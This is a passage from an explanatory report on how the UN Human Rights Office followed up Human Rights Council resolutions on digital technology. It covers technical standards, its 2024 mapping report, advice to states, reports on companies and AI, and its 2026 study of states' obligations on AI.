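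### Technology companies and technical standards

The documented link between the Advisory Committee's report and OHCHR's later work is modest. In resolution 47/23, the UN Human Rights Council told OHCHR to take account of relevant work by a long list of bodies when it prepared the two consultations and reports. The list includes the Advisory Committee, the treaty bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications), companies and universities. OHCHR therefore had to consider the Committee's work but did not have to use it.

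The report on companies, A/HRC/50/56, came out in 2022. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* followed in 2023, after a consultation in Geneva on 15 February.

The 2022 report covers how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies in practice. Under the Principles, a company must avoid causing or contributing to harm, and must also try to prevent harm from customers' use of its products. For example, if a police force uses a company's face-matching software to find and arrest peaceful protesters, the arrests are directly linked to the company's product even though the company did not make them. The company should therefore have asked before the sale what the police wanted the software for. In 2023 OHCHR cited the 2022 report for the rule that this responsibility covers all of a company's business relationships, wherever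 the affected people live.

OHCHR was already helping companies with human rights due diligence when the Council invited it to "continue" doing so in resolution 47/23. OHCHR's B-Tech project publishes guidance on the Guiding Principles for the technology industry.

The report on standards covered technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing something so that others can repeat it. Wi-Fi and the JPEG picture format are examples. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, but a phone that didn't meet the Wi-Fi standard would be hard to sell.

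OHCHR's best example is HTTP, the set of rules that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. HTTP has no built-in encryption. Anyone who controls part of the network between a reader and a website, such as an employer or an intelligence agency, can therefore see which page the reader opened and alter it on the way. According to OHCHR, such weaknesses contributed to the rise of mass surveillance programmes. HTTPS, a newer version, encrypts the same traffic, and most web services now use it. Someone who looks up the symptoms of an illness therefore gets more privacy without having to know that either standard exists. Law enforcement agencies object that encryption makes crime harder to investigate.

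A standard can also help people challenge censorship. In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open group that writes many of the internet's standards, introduced error code 451, "unavailable for legal reasons". A website that has to block a page can send this code, so readers learn that the page was blocked because of a legal order and can contest it. The code only helps if the website sends it, and a government that wants to hide its censorship can tell the website not to.

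OHCHR found that most of the people who make these decisions have engineering or science backgrounds, and that many work for large companies from a few countries. According to figures presented in 2021, Americans made up 38.9% of participants at IETF meetings, and one estimate put women's share at 15%. A large company from a developed country pays 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the part of ITU that sets telecommunication standards, while small firms and companies from developing countries pay 3,975 francs or less. Member states can also object when a civil society group applies to join ITU.

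Some standards bodies gave different reasons for the small part human rights play, arguing that standards are technical, not political, and that human rights reviews would slow the work down and raise costs. The HTTP example is a good answer to the first argument. The second has some merit, since a full review of every plug and file format would waste a lot of time. OHCHR suggested screening proposals early to find the high-risk ones, which would address much of this objection.

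OHCHR was firmer about governments, saying they must not support a standard that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy and must disregard any standard incompatible with human rights law. They keep these obligations even when they let a standards body fill in the details of a law.

### Where did the mapping report come from?

Resolution 47/23 does not request the systematic UN review that the Advisory Committee called for. Global Partners Digital (2023) believed that it did, and traced OHCHR's standards report back to the Committee's call. That report is about how engineers agree on internet protocols, and is not a systematic UN review either. OHCHR does not cite the Committee's study in its analysis of the effects of standards, the obstacles and the remedies.

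The map requested in resolution 53/29 comes much closer to what the Committee called for. The Committee's report may have influenced that request, but the UN Human Rights Council had wanted a map since 2019, before the Committee wrote it.

OHCHR finished the map, A/HRC/56/45, in 2024. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for students in a simulated Council session, reprints text from it. OHCHR found that the UN's human rights bodies had produced an "astounding" amount of work on technology. Special procedures alone had discussed digital matters in at least 135 reports. The map sorts it all by theme, starting with access to the internet, shutdowns, hate speech, disinformation and social media. OHCHR acknowledged that the themes overlap and the map is incomplete.

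OHCHR called the volume of work encouraging, but it may discourage an official who has a month to draft a law on facial recognition. Nobody can read 135 reports in that time, and most of them will not answer the official's question. One of the gaps in the map was the lack of detailed advice for states and companies that ask for it. OHCHR put a public list of the special procedures' reports on its website, although the Council had not asked for one in resolution 53/29. The list makes the reports easier to find, but someone still has to apply them to the draft law.

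Scott Campbell, a senior OHCHR official, presented the mapping report to the Council in July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights and New and Emerging* (2024). That December, Campbell also completed OHCHR's *Twenty years in the implementation of outcomes of the World Summit* (2024), a submission to another UN body. According to the submission, states have often raised digital questions when reviewing one another's human rights records, but "with limited scope and depth". It also calls for more awareness and more accurate interpretation of human rights law, and for enough money to support states.

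Luxembourg's UN mission in Geneva listed the map among the papers for the informal meeting of 9 July 2024 on what more the Council should do about new technology.

### Advice to states, and a second report on companies

In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council invited the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) to help governments write laws on digital technology. The Council went further in resolution 53/29, asking the High Commissioner to expand the office's capacity, including in the regions, and to advise states that request help.

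OHCHR reported at least one concrete result from this period. Its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2025) states that Zambia's Cyber Crimes Act, enacted in April 2025, incorporated some of the office's recommendations. The act includes protection for children online. It is hard to judge how much this achieved, because OHCHR did not list the recommendations, and its own mapping report names cybercrime laws among those that governments use to restrict expression unduly. OHCHR also did not connect the advice to resolution 53/29.

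Meanwhile, OHCHR was running out of money. Global Issues' *Human rights cannot wait* (2026) reported that it had laid off roughly 300 of its 2,000 staff and reduced its presence in 17 countries. The High Commissioner, Volker Türk, said the office was in "survival mode". It is hard to see how OHCHR could expand its regional capacity under these conditions. In a June 2025 letter, OHCHR (2025) had already told the Council that it could not deliver five regional workshops on children's safety in the digital environment, or the report on them. The Council had ordered both in a separate resolution, 56/6.

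OHCHR did deliver the other report that the Council requested in resolution 53/29, on the Guiding Principles and technology companies. It presented the report to the 59th session in mid-2025. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the report focuses on AI and covers how AI is changing work and the respective duties of states and companies. It continues from the 2022 report, so any influence from the Advisory Committee is indirect.

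OHCHR's report is easily confused with A/HRC/59/53, which the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a group of independent experts, submitted to the same session. A/HRC/59/53 concerns states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. A hospital that buys software to sort its patients would consult the Working Group's report first, while the software's maker would consult OHCHR's.

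The Secretary-General also called on OHCHR to develop guidance for the whole UN system on human rights due diligence in its own use of digital technology, and OHCHR has since written it. The Council noted the guidance in both 47/23 and 53/29, but neither the Council nor the Committee can take much credit for it because the call came from the Secretary-General.

### The 2026 study of states' obligations

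According to UN Geneva, resolution 59/11 gives OHCHR two main tasks. The first was the study of what the law requires of states and companies, due at the Council's 62nd session in mid-2026. The second is to hold a meeting of governments, companies, civil society and others before the 64th session in early 2027, and to submit a summary report to that session.

OHCHR published a study on 18 June 2026 and submitted it to the 62nd session. The study's title, subject and timing all fit the first task. Two pages summarize it: *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, and *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, from CADE, a project that supports civil society in digital policy.

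The study extends human rights due diligence to states, though people mostly discuss it as a task for companies. OHCHR argued that a government has to keep checking an AI system for as long as the system is in use, and look for harm to groups as well as to individuals. For example, a housing office might use software that gives applicants from one district slightly lower scores. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which may look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares the results for all districts, and the housing office is the one with the data.

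OHCHR recommended that states:

- assess the effects on human rights before and during use, and publish the results;
- keep a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use;
- write human rights safeguards into contracts with suppliers;
- let people contest a decision and have a human review it;
- refrain from using a system, or prohibit a use, if they cannot reduce the risk enough.

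The last item goes further than the Council did in 2023, when it mentioned "unacceptable risk" without saying what governments should do about it. OHCHR also named areas where this caution matters most, including policing, border control, welfare and the military. These areas are broad, so a ministry still has to work out which uses within them it should give up.

The Council had asked about new digital technologies in general, but OHCHR's study is mainly about AI. That focus leaves the same loophole as resolution 53/29 for simple calculations like the one behind the Australian debts, even though the study's list includes welfare. The underlying law is harder to avoid, because the right to social security does not depend on the kind of software used.

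### Further work on standards

OHCHR also kept working on technical standards. In mid-2025 it asked for comments, by 26 August, on a draft called "New models for human rights in technical standards development organizations". In the invitation, OHCHR described the draft as a continuation of the 2023 report and based it on resolution 47/23. The final version appears to be *Making technical standards work for humanity*, which OHCHR published in autumn 2025.

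This study began before the Council adopted 59/11, so it was not a result of that resolution. Appelquist and de Vries (2026) recall in *Further Aligning W3C's Program of Technical Work with Human Rights* that the study took two years and that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains standards for websites, heard about its progress in April 2024, fifteen months before the resolution was adopted.

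In the study, OHCHR proposed four "building blocks": wider participation, procedures within standards bodies for considering human rights, closer collaboration with outside groups, and the use of human rights to guide policy. The second is the most practical. A standards body could, for example, flag a proposal that may affect people's rights and review it before the engineers settle the design.

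Standards bodies have begun to respond. ITU (2026) examined how other organisations handle human rights and what ITU itself could do. OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a set of slides for an IETF meeting, describes draft ITU guidelines with 15 screening questions and with checks before work starts, once a draft exists, and before adoption. At W3C, Appelquist and de Vries propose an annual human rights report, broader reviews of new standards, and fee waivers to bring in more people. W3C's Advisory Board has endorsed their paper, but W3C itself has not.

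These are still proposals, but they are the clearest case of the Council's resolutions reaching the people who build the technology. The W3C paper opens with OHCHR's 2025 study, which OHCHR traces to resolution 47/23. Only the claim that the Committee's report led to the choice of standards as a topic relies on Global Partners Digital's account.

### The advisory service

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. The Compact acknowledges OHCHR's efforts to provide an "advisory service on human rights in the digital space". Governments and other organisations can ask the service for expert advice and practical guidance, for instance on whether a draft law on social media would restrict lawful speech.

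The service addresses the gap in detailed advice that OHCHR had described in its mapping report. It also resembles the advice to states that the Council had requested in resolution 53/29, though the Compact covers more than governments. No document links the service to the Advisory Committee, and all UN members negotiated the Compact separately.

States supported the service on the condition that OHCHR run it within its existing mandate and "with voluntary resources", which means donors have to pay for it. According to the United Nations page that tracks the Compact, OHCHR planned to pilot the service on a narrow range of topics in 2025 and expand it in 2026 if it had the money. OHCHR held an event to promote the service with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. The page lists the expansion as "in progress", with fundraising still to come.

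In the June 2026 study, OHCHR was still directing governments to its advisory services. These services compete for donor funding with the rest of the office's work, for which Türk was seeking $400 million that year. They also depend on governments asking for advice, which a government that plans to use new technology against its critics is unlikely to do.
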